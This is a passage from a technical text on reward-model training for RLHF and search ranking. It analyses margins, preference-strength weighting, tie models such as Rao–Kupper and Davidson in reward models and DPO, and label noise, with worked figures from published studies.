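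The two items are in the same order in every column, so the margin does not change search results, but it does change a policy trained on the score. In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and a 60% majority, a margin of 3 raises the best policy's probability of giving the preferred answer from 0.69 to 0.99. No single value of β corrects all three rows of the table.

### Trials of constant margins

Search researchers tried margins early and chose a rule without one. Burges and colleagues wrote ten candidate update rules for LambdaRank. Most included a margin, so training kept pushing the scores of two correctly ordered documents apart until they differed by a set amount. Some rules used a fixed step proportional to the NDCG gain from swapping the documents, and others used a push that worked like a spring. The rule that did best on their web validation data multiplied RankNet's gradient by the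 NDCG gain. RankNet's gradient never quite reaches zero, so this rule keeps separating documents without a threshold.

Burges and colleagues' choice of rule is weak evidence against margins, because they based it on a single data set and, for lack of space, published no results for the other nine rules. The rules also differed in more than the margin, so the chosen rule may have performed best because its gradient is smooth.

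Eighteen years later, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared losses for reward models and reported figures. In *Skywork-Reward*, they repeatedly trained a language model with 27 billion parameters on about 80,000 preference pairs, using a different loss each time, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In this table, s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

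| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−d)) | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| Logistic with temperature T | log(1 + e^(−d/T)) | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Squared distance from the margin | (d − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Separate label for each answer | log(1 + e^(−s_w)) + log(1 + e^(s_l)) | 87.6 | 74.9 |

Two focal losses, which give more weight to pairs that are hard for the model, scored 93.6 and 93.4, and a variant with a differently curved logarithm scored 92.9. Liu and colleagues concluded that no alternative consistently beat the ordinary logistic loss, but they did not determine why.

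The second row helps show how much the small differences mean. A temperature only changes the unit of the scores, so in theory it should not affect their order, yet the chat result moved by 1.5 points. Cleaning the data also changed the results. Liu and colleagues found that about 5,000 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark. When they removed the affected pairs and retrained the model with the logistic loss, its average rose by 0.5 points, as much as the logistic loss's lead over the hinge loss. In this trial, a constant margin brought no visible benefit, which is consistent with the algebra, but the result does not establish that the hinge loss is worse.

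Unlike the other margin losses, the squared loss also penalizes gaps larger than m. If a share p of people prefer item A to item B, the average loss is lowest when A scores m(2p − 1) higher than B, which is half the margin for a 75% majority.

The classifier method in the bottom row came last by almost five points, which is surprising because it did well in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a whole language model instead of a small model on top of a fixed representation, so the earlier good results may not carry over to the usual kind of reward model.

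### Margins based on grades and ratings

None of these trials of reward-model losses used information about how much better one answer was. In web search, the relevance grades provide this information. A document with grade 4 differs more from one with grade 0 than from one with grade 3, but RankNet with hard labels treats both pairs alike. LambdaRank weights pairs by this difference. Its update includes the factor 2^lᵢ − 2^lⱼ, where lᵢ and lⱼ are the two grades. The factor is 15 for grades 4 and 0, 8 for grades 4 and 3, and 1 for grades 1 and 0. It changes how strongly a pair affects the update but doesn't require any particular gap between the two scores.

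Each pair's margin could instead be the difference between the two items' grades. Scores equal to the grades would then meet every margin exactly, so pairwise training would come close to fitting the grades themselves, which RankNet's developers had called a harder problem than ranking requires. GBRank, at least in the form that Chapelle and Chang list, uses a margin of 1 for every pair.

The idea of giving training examples different margins is older than RankNet. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trace it to a 1999 method by Herbrich and Weston for support vector machines that classify single items.

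Comparisons of answers have no grades behind them, so a developer has to ask annotators how strong each preference is. Meta did this for its language model Llama 2. Its annotators chose the better answer and rated the difference on a four-point scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained their reward models with the loss −log σ(d − m), where m depended on the rating. They tried two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness and measured its accuracy on new comparisons:

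| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy, small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy, large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

In *Llama 2*, small margins improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points overall and by 1.3 points on the clearest pairs. Large margins added another 0.3 points on the clearest pairs but reduced accuracy on the closest pairs to below the level without a margin. The paper gives no error ranges. The researchers held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 batches, so the helpfulness test set had at most 14,000 pairs and each overall accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The comparison between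 models is more precise than that figure suggests because they were tested on the same pairs, but the overall gain is still small. The researchers considered the clear pairs the most important for improving the language model, which favors using margins.

The margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, so that a histogram of them split into two groups. The split was sharper with the large margins. The researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change and suggested work on calibration. Before PPO they standardized the rewards, which resets the scores' average and spread but leaves the two groups separate.

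*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Llama 3's reward model uses the Llama 2 objective without the margin term because the improvements from the margin diminished as the amount of data grew. The paper gives no figures for this.

The logistic loss suggests why strength ratings would help less as the number of comparisons grows. Annotators agree more often when the answers clearly differ, as Meta's researchers observed for Llama 2. If 95% of them would prefer A in one kind of pair and 60% in another, the loss without a margin leads to score gaps of 2.94 and 0.41 once the model has seen enough similar comparisons. When comparisons are scarce, strength ratings provide information about these differences that the model would eventually learn from the labels alone.

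Meta kept collecting the ratings for Llama 3 and used them to select data, training only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". This selection could also have made the margin less useful. In the Llama 2 scheme, the two remaining ratings had margins of 1 and 2/3, or 3 and 2, and margins so close together act much like a constant. Without figures, we can't separate this effect from the effect of more data.

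Selecting pairs by strength of preference discards more of them as a language model improves. During the work on Llama 2, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" increased sharply, because both answers were often good. Llama 3's annotators edited some of the preferred answers to improve them, which gave the reward model a third answer ranked above the other two.

Most developers do not use the strength of a rater's preference. According to Lambert, they still usually reduce ratings to a preferred and a rejected answer, and margins have not become standard.

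### Strength as a margin or as a weight

The strength of a preference can also multiply the loss, as in LambdaRank. The scaled loss is m · log(1 + e^(−d)), where m is no longer a required gap but a weight. A pair with weight 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with weight 1. The two uses of strength affect different pairs, as the pushes for a pair with m = 3 show:

| Score gap | Plain logistic | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
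|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 (right order) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A margin mainly causes training to keep separating the scores of pairs that are already in the right order. It hardly changes the gradient on a badly misordered pair, because that gradient is already close to its maximum size of 1. Weighting pairs by preference strength instead concentrates training on strong preferences that the scorer gets wrong.

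Weights can also keep the score gap equal to the log-odds of the preference where margins would change it. If everyone rates a preference as equally strong, the same weight multiplies the loss terms for both choices and cancels, so a 75% majority still produces a gap of 1.10.

The two losses can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better, with strength 1, and 40% find B significantly better, with strength 3. Under the scaled loss, the total strength is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, which puts B ahead by log 2 = 0.69. The margin loss puts A ahead by 0.40, almost the same as without strength ratings. A developer who chooses the scaled loss therefore allows a strong minority preference to outweigh a weak majority preference. Accuracy on test pairs cannot show whether this is right, because that depends on how people's wishes ought to be combined.

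In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed the scaled loss for reward models trained on rated preferences. Chittepu and colleagues report that Wang's group found it performed better than Llama 2's margin loss. LambdaRank had used the same kind of factor since 2006, though its weight also depends on the positions of the two documents.

### Margins from comparing two preferences

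Both methods assume that a rating means the same thing to all annotators. One annotator's "better" may be another's "slightly better", even when they agree on which answer is preferable. Some researchers avoid ratings by taking margins from reward models. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), Qin, Feng and Yang adjust the margin according to the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human ratings. Others average the score gaps of several reward models. These margins require no extra annotation, but any errors in the models' score gaps carry over into training.

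Chittepu and colleagues instead ask for a further comparison. An annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. If it is the first, the loss is

−log σ( (s_A − s_B) − (s_C − s_D) )

When two preferences differ in strength, the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in the weaker one serves as the margin for the stronger one. The two preferences can belong to different prompts, because each gap is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so any offset shared by that prompt's scores cancels. A precedent is MACBETH, a 1994 method from decision analysis that builds a numerical scale of value from judgments about differences.

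Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference and scoring D above C. Even so, the loss fluctuated and could grow uncontrollably, since nothing limited the margins. Chittepu and colleagues therefore kept each margin between 0 and a chosen maximum and computed it with a slowly changing copy of the model.

The main experiments use this method in DPO, where a margin acts directly on the policy. With β = 0.1, the value used for Llama 3, a margin of 1 requires the policy to raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to the starting model. Among other DPO-like methods with margins, ODPO adds an offset taken from a reward model, SLiC uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin, and IPO trains the gap toward a fixed value.

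Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback, a public data set in which language models scored the answers. In the first experiment, they derived the comparisons between preferences from those scores. In the second, they used only 5,000 preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two preferences was stronger. The win rates in this table are against plain DPO, with a larger reward model as the judge.

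| Method | Test accuracy, first experiment | Win rate, first experiment | Win rate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | | |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Margin from score difference | 71.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weight from score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Margin from a weaker preference, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Margin from a weaker preference, balanced pairs | 80.0% | 57.8% | |

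In the "balanced" version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger of a pair, while random pairing puts strong preferences in that role more often. Balancing raised accuracy by almost nine points over plain DPO but produced worse answers than random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced version got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones, and they suspect it overfitted to noise in the weak ones.

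Information about preference strength helped the policy in the first experiment when used as a margin. Margins based on score differences gave a win rate of 61.3%, against 54.9% for a constant margin. Using the same differences as weights gave 53.7%, although accuracy was slightly higher. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported an advantage for the scaled loss, possibly because they were training reward models. In DPO, a margin that keeps pushing correctly ordered pairs apart also keeps changing the policy, and accuracy does not measure this benefit.

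Most of the evidence for comparing preferences instead of using scores comes from the second experiment. In the first, the two methods' error ranges overlap (62.4 ± 1.1 and 61.3 ± 1.2). In the second, comparing preferences leads by five points, but the ranges overlap again on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test judged by a language model (11.1 ± 1.2 and 10.4 ± 1.1 after a correction for answer length). The judge used for the win rates was also trained on UltraFeedback, and its verdicts matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of a sample of prompts.

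Chittepu and colleagues used two comparisons of preferences for every original preference, or about 10,000 additional judgments for 5,000 preferences. Each judgment involves reading up to four answers, whereas a strength rating takes one more click on a pair the annotator has already read. A developer could instead spend the same budget on thousands of new ordinary comparisons, but the published results do not include that alternative.

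## Ties between equally good items

Margins and strength ratings describe pairs that have a winner, but people often find two items equally good. Llama 2's annotators had to choose a better answer even when they were unsure, and the reward models predicted those choices only slightly better than chance.

A developer can treat a tie in four ways:

- drop the pair
- make the judge pick a winner anyway
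- record the tie and train with a target of 0.5
- use a probability model in which a tie is a third outcome, alongside a win for either item

Forcing a choice is closer to the 0.5 target than it looks. Let o be A's score minus B's. If the judge names A, the slope of the logistic pairwise loss with respect to o is σ(o) − 1. If the judge names B, it is σ(o). A judge who picks at random produces each slope half the time, so the average is

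½ (σ(o) − 1) + ½ σ(o) = σ(o) − ½

When two items are equally good, a pairwise logistic loss can use a soft target of 0.5 or a forced label that names one item the winner at random. Suppose the model scores the first item higher by o = 1. The slope of the loss with respect to o is always 0.23 with the soft target. With forced labels, it is −0.27 when the first item is labeled the winner and 0.73 when the second is. These average to 0.23, so the two methods have the same expected gradient, but the forced choice adds noise.

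Having judges pick a winner between equally good answers is equivalent, on average, to training with a target of 0.5, but only if they pick at random. If a judge settles doubtful cases in favor of the longer answer, the model learns to reward length. Even when the picks are random, a large reward model that can recognize individual answers can lower its training loss by memorizing the picks. With a target of 0.5, memorization doesn't help, because the loss for the pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

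Dropping ties avoids both problems but wastes information when the scorer bases its scores on content. Suppose two pages are equally relevant but one has far more pictures. Training on the tie pushes the weight on pictures toward zero, unless other features offset the difference. If the developer drops the pair, only the remaining comparisons can correct that weight.

### Ties as a third outcome

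The statisticians Rao and Kupper published a model of ties in 1967. They reasoned that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough will miss small differences. Suppose the judge perceives the true difference o plus a random error with a logistic distribution, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold, log θ, and otherwise declares a tie. With p_A and p_B for the items' strengths (p = e^s), this gives

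P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + θ p_B) = σ(o − log θ)

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_B + θ p_A) = σ(−o − log θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

At θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two items of equal strength tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one-third for θ = 2, one-half for θ = 3 and two-thirds for θ = 5.

The loss for a win is the negative logarithm of σ(d − log θ), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's:

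log(1 + e^(log θ − d))

This is the logistic pairwise loss with a margin of log θ. If a developer sets a constant margin of 1 by hand, θ is 2.72, which implies that equally good items tie 46% of the time.

The logistic loss with a margin matches the Rao–Kupper loss only for wins, so a developer who adds the margin but drops the ties does not recover the Rao–Kupper scores. Suppose judgments follow the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2.72, and A wins 75% of the comparisons that have a winner. The true gap between the two items' scores is then 0.76, and 41% of all judgments are ties. Training without the ties gives a gap of 1.10 with the plain logistic loss and 1.78, more than twice the true value, with a margin of 1. Keeping the margin and including the ties gives the correct gap of 0.76.

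The loss for a tie has a simple form too:

−log P(tie) = log(1 + e^(log θ − o)) + log(1 + e^(log θ + o)) − log(θ² − 1)

The last term is constant if θ is fixed. The other two are the losses for a win by A and a win by B, so a tie counts as one full win for each item, rather than the half win each gets with a target of 0.5. The Rao–Kupper model therefore pushes the scores of tied items together harder than a target of 0.5 does, and the slope of its loss is σ(o + log θ) − σ(log θ − o).

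Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He wanted the ratio between the two items' chances of winning to equal the ratio of their strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper's formulas break this rule. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A p_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(p_A p_B) / (p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A p_B))

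In Davidson's model, the parameter ν controls how common ties are, and equal items tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). As ν approaches zero, the slope of the loss for a tie approaches the slope under RankNet's target of 0.5, so RankNet's treatment of ties is a limiting case of this model.

The next table is for one tied pair in which the scorer currently scores A higher by 1. A positive slope means training reduces the gap. In the last two rows, the parameters are set so that equal items tie one-third of the time.

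| Treatment of the tie | Slope at o = 1 |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 0 |
| Force a choice, judge names A | −0.27 |
| Force a choice, judge names B | 0.73 |
| Target of 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.42 |

The treatments also give different score gaps for the same votes. Suppose 57.6% of judges prefer A, 15.5% prefer B and 26.9% call a tie. The Rao–Kupper model fits these votes exactly with θ = 2 and a gap of 1.00, and Davidson's model fits them exactly with ν = 0.45 and a gap of 1.31. Dropping the ties also gives 1.31, because Davidson's model leaves the odds among decisive votes unchanged. Giving ties a target of 0.5 results in a gap of 0.90.

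A researcher therefore cannot tell from votes on a single pair which gap is right, and would need many pairs with different gaps to see which model better predicts the number of ties. Dropping ties loses data without distorting the scores if Davidson's model is correct, but it exaggerates the gaps if Rao and Kupper's is. Every treatment here puts A ahead and changes only the size of the gap, so the choice matters more for a reward than for a sorted list.

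### Conflicting results from web search

RankNet's developers saw the 0.5 target as a principled way to train on documents that should rank equally. Burges and colleagues tested it on artificial data, using a random polynomial to score the documents and dividing the scores into six grades. Each artificial query had 50 documents. They trained a network with ten hidden units either on the untied pairs alone or on all pairs, and measured the share of test pairs in the right order. (Their text calls the figures errors, but they match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.)

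| Training documents | Untied pairs | All pairs | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,060 | 2,450 | 0.595 | 0.596 |
| 500 | 10,282 | 12,250 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| 1,000 | 20,452 | 24,500 | 0.681 | 0.682 |
| 5,000 | 101,858 | 122,500 | 0.690 | 0.688 |

Burges and colleagues concluded that training on ties made little difference, at least for this kind of data.

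In *Learning to Rank with Ties*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2008) added ties to statistical models of paired comparisons and trained the scorer by gradient boosting. Including ties improved NDCG on three public collections.

The data could explain much of the disagreement. Ties could do little to improve accuracy in RankNet's test. Using 5,000 training documents instead of 1,000 gave five times as many untied pairs but raised accuracy by only 0.009, and adding ties increased the number of pairs by just 20%. The artificial ties were also inexact, since two documents in the same grade usually had different underlying scores.

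Ties can be far more common among real documents than in RankNet's largest test, where they made up 17% of pairs. If only 2 of 20 documents for a query are relevant, 36 pairs have a winner and 154 are ties, so a method that drops ties discards 81% of the pairs.

A small change in the scores can also affect NDCG and pairwise accuracy differently. It can replace the document at the top of a list, which matters most for NDCG, but leave nearly all other pairs in the same order, so pairwise accuracy hardly changes.

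The difference in tie models is, on its own, the least convincing explanation for the two studies' different results, because a target of 0.5 and the Rao–Kupper loss both pull tied scores together. But the Rao–Kupper model also puts a margin on wins, which could explain part of its advantage. The studies also differ in data, type of scorer and measure. RankNet's result is too narrow to justify dropping ties in general, and the later study is better evidence for real search data.

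### Ties in early reward models

The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues could call two clips equally good or say they could not compare them. The researchers trained the reward model with a target of 0.5 for each clip in an equally good pair, and left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

RankNet used a target probability of 0.5 both for ties and for pairs whose order was unknown. Training on this target pulls the two items' scores together, but a judge's inability to compare two clips is no reason to give them similar scores.

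Ties were fairly common in the Atari experiments where a program replaced the human judge. Points are rare in some games, so two short clips often both earned nothing and the program reported a tie. Christiano and colleagues wrote that ties still provide significant information "as long as they are not too common". If every comparison were a tie, a scorer that gave all clips the same score would fit the data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues did not report a run without ties.

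InstructGPT's labelers could tie answers too, and the interface encouraged ties between answers that seemed similar in quality. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training. If a labeler sorts nine answers into three tied groups of three, 9 of the 36 pairs are ties and 27 remain.

In *WebGPT*, another OpenAI team (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Contractors compared two answers on a five-point scale with "equally good" in the middle. To train the reward model, the team reduced the scale to better, worse or equal, and kept ties as soft 50% labels.

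The time needed to collect comparisons may explain why WebGPT kept ties and InstructGPT dropped them. Each WebGPT comparison took a contractor about ten minutes on average, and the final reward models trained on only about 16,000 of them. Dropping a tie would have meant losing all the work on that comparison. When an InstructGPT labeler tied two answers in a ranking, the ranking usually still supplied other pairs containing those answers. Neither team published a comparison of the two treatments.

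Nakano and colleagues also counted a tie as half a win when they compared systems, so their best model's 56% preference rate against human-written answers includes half of the ties. When they measured agreement, they gave two labelers half credit if one named a winner and the other called a tie. By this measure, labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

### The bias from forced choices

Many preference data sets contain no ties because annotators had to pick one item from each pair. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this distorts a reward model. They also proposed, to their knowledge for the first time, the Rao–Kupper model for human preferences in RLHF.

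Their analysis makes two assumptions. Judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, and a judge who would have called a tie picks either answer with equal probability. The share of judges who name A is then P(A wins) + ½ P(tie). A Bradley–Terry reward model with enough data reproduces this share. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap it learns is

o + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) e^(−o)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ e^(−o)) ]

where o is the true gap. The second term is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to o, so the learned gap is too small, and its size never exceeds

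log( (1 + θ²) / (2θ) )

The bound is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.62 for θ = 10. For θ = 5, the formula gives the following gaps:

| True gap | Learned gap | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 28% |
| 6 | 5.05 | 16% |

The learned gap increases with the true one, so the order of the answers stays correct, and a search engine or best-of-n sampling would be unaffected. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, if two answers start out equally likely and their true gap is 1, the best policy gives the better one a probability of 0.88. With the learned gap of 0.58, that probability falls to 0.76. Lowering β would restore the small gaps but overstate the large ones.

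A target of 0.5 has the same bias as a random choice because their expected gradients are equal. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the soft labels in WebGPT remove the noise of forced choices but still compress the gaps. Whether this compression is an error depends on the model of the judges. Davidson's model also implies that 0.5 targets make the gaps too small, but by a different amount.

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea with a randomly generated "true" reward and labels drawn from the Rao–Kupper model. They trained two identical networks, one with the tie model and one with the ordinary loss after assigning winners to the ties at random. The tie model's reward gaps were closer to the true gaps, by an average of 0.021 for θ = 2, 0.024 for θ = 5 and 0.035 for θ = 10. These improvements are small compared with the theoretical bounds, even though the labels came from the model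 being tested.

For data without ties, they proposed computing each pair's bias during training and subtracting it from the scorer's gap before calculating the loss. Taken literally, this correction goes the wrong way. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it enlarges the gap inside the loss, and the scorer can match the labels with an even smaller gap of its own. For θ = 2 and a true gap of 1, ordinary training learns a gap of 0.90, and the correction as described learns 0.80. Adding the bias would give exactly 1. Adding it would also make the method a kind of margin, as Liu and colleagues describe it, so the mistake may be in the description rather than the experiments.

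They applied the correction in DPO to Anthropic's public data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With a 160-million-parameter language model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% for plain DPO to 60.4% for θ = 5, the best of three values. The baseline was barely better than guessing, and the model was too small to write meaningful answers. With 2.8 billion parameters and θ = 5, the corrected model beat plain DPO in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% judged by Qwen2, two larger language models. These rates exclude comparisons judged as ties.

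The value θ = 5 is hard to reconcile with how rarely the same two models labeled pairs as ties. When Liu and colleagues asked them whether the two answers in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good, Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier reward models that gave 83.6% of these pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94. Even after reversing the bias in those gaps, the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 5 predicts ties in at least 7% of all pairs. The correction may have helped for some reason other than accurately describing how judges see ties.

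### Ties in direct preference optimization

DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it has become since the start of training, so two answers can have equal scores even if the policy is more likely to write one of them. If the starting model writes A ten times as often as B, training on a tie between them pushes the policy toward that same ten-to-one ratio. This is correct under the KL-penalized objective, because the optimal policy changes the ratio between two answers only if their rewards differ.

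In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), published shortly before Liu and colleagues' work, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models in DPO. They set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good answers tie half the time.

Two of the three experiments were in translation. For each sentence, a language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 translations, and an automatic measure scored them against a human translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The third experiment used human comparisons of summaries. An initial DPO run on all the data was used to select the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties.

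Chen and colleagues first added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner. The results got worse in all three experiments, which supports the common practice of training only on clear preferences. Llama 3's developers followed this practice. For the same purpose, Qwen2's developers had a reward model select only the best and worst of several answers.

With either tie model, including the same pairs in training produced policies that translated and summarized about as well as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs. These policies also stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

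Chen and colleagues also examined the score gaps on new Chinese–English pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the gap across pairs for β = 0.1. The last two columns show how often the gap led to the right label for clear and tied pairs. The Davidson row uses the Davidson rule to choose the label. The other rows use the Rao–Kupper rule, under which a tie is the most likely outcome if the gap is smaller than 0.85.

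| Training | Gap, clear pairs | Gap, tied pairs | Clear pairs right | Ties right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

A model trained only on clear pairs, with ties dropped, produces score gaps on tied pairs as large as those on pairs that really differ. These gaps are arbitrary, and their average is near zero only because large positive and negative gaps cancel. Most of the model's predicted probabilities for tied pairs are close to 0 or 1, even though the two translations are almost equally good.

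None of these runs used the simpler soft label, a target of 0.5 for ties. The tie models' advantage over ordinary DPO could come just from no longer labeling a winner in nearly equal pairs, which the soft label would also achieve. Chen and colleagues also constructed their ties from automatic scores instead of asking people.

In DPO training, Liu and colleagues varied the share of pairs that language models had labeled as ties and compared the Rao–Kupper loss with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The Rao–Kupper model's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when all the pairs were ties. With Llama 3 as the labeler and Qwen2 as the judge, it stayed above 50% once ties made up more than a fifth of the data. The win rate was slightly lower when Qwen2 was the labeler and Llama 3 the judge.

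The result for ties alone is good evidence against forcing choices between equal answers, but not good evidence that ties teach a policy anything new. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every score gap is zero. The loss for a tie is then already at its minimum, with a gradient of zero, so a policy trained only on ties should stay where it started. The comparison is in effect between the starting model and one that learned from nearly arbitrary preferences. Liu and colleagues name the lack of ties labeled by people as the main limitation of their work.

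### Testing whether equal answers score equally

In web search, a large score gap between equally good documents does no harm, because one of them has to appear first anyway. But a policy trained on the score responds to the gap. If "red" and "green" are both correct answers but "red" scores 1 higher, the best policy at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by 7.4, which reduces variety without improving accuracy.

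RewardBench 2 tests how reward models score equally good answers, using 102 prompts that have many correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand with help from AI models. Part of a model's grade is for accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. If "red" scores 6, "green" scores 3 and a wrong answer scores 2, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer.

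The reward model with the highest overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on ties. The best ties score in the published list of top models was 90.6, from a language model acting as a judge. Ties scores correlated less with best-of-n performance than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did, which Malik and colleagues attribute to their tasks not testing this skill. Best-of-n sampling also would not reveal unequal scores among correct answers, because it returns a correct answer whichever one scores highest. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still lists ties among the benchmark's six parts.

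The benchmark does not compare ways of training on ties. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with the ordinary logistic loss on preferred and rejected answers. Their best model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.3 on ties, and their best with 8 billion scored 76.4. A larger pretrained network can apparently learn to give equally good answers similar scores without a tie model, although training with a tie model might achieve this with less data or a smaller network.

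## Label noise in preference pairs

Forced choices between equally good answers put arbitrary winners into the data, but a recorded preference can mislead in other ways too. An annotator may click the wrong button, skim a long answer, or like a style that most users dislike. Researchers call all of this label noise, although the causes differ and each calls for its own remedy:

| Source | Example | Effect of more labels | Remedy |
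|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | A misclick | Directions become clear, gaps stay too small | Put the flip rate into the loss |
| Real disagreement | Some people want short answers, others long ones | The share on each side becomes clear | Keep the share as a soft target |
| Unreliable annotators | A contractor answers without reading | Depends on who supplies them | Estimate each annotator's reliability |
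| Systematic bias | Annotators favor the longer answer | The error becomes more firmly established | Change the way of collecting judgments, or model the bias |

Real disagreement counts as noise only if the data are meant to capture a single right answer.

### Random flips and the shrinking gap

Suppose that a share P of careful judgments would favor A over B, and that random mistakes then reverse each label with probability ε. The share of recorded labels that favor A is

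P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so P′ lies on the same side of one half as P and the majority preference does not change. But a scorer learns a smaller gap from the labels. With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.74, and the gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

| True share | Recorded share, ε = 0.2 | True gap | Learned gap |
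|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels is flipped, small score gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size, a factor of 1 − 2ε. Large gaps shrink more because the recorded share of preferences for either item cannot exceed 1 − ε, which caps every gap at log 4 ≈ 1.39. Because the shrinkage is uneven, no single value of β can correct for it in a policy trained on the score.

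The Bradley–Terry model allows for some mistakes, but it assumes that they become rarer as the score gap between two items grows, which isn't true of misclicks. At a gap of 5, the model predicts that only 0.7% of labels will favor the worse item.

The guarantee about order covers only items that annotators compare directly. Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and the data contain many comparisons of A with D, B with C, and C with D, but no others. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the gap between A and D shrinks from 4 to 1.3. The gaps from B to C and from C to D each shrink from 1.5 to 0.8, which puts B about 1.6 above D and so ahead of A. This can't happen if annotators compare every pair equally often, because the Bradley–Terry scores then rank items by number of wins, and flips at a constant rate don't change that ranking.

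Noise that varies between pairs is more harmful than uniform noise because it can change the ranking. Suppose the true scores of A and B are 3 and 2 points above C's, but A is long and technical, so mistakes reverse 40% of the labels for A against C and only 5% of those for B against C. The learned gaps are 0.37 for A over C and 1.68 for B over C, so B ranks above A even though no pair has a flip rate above one half.

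### How hard a contradicted pair pulls

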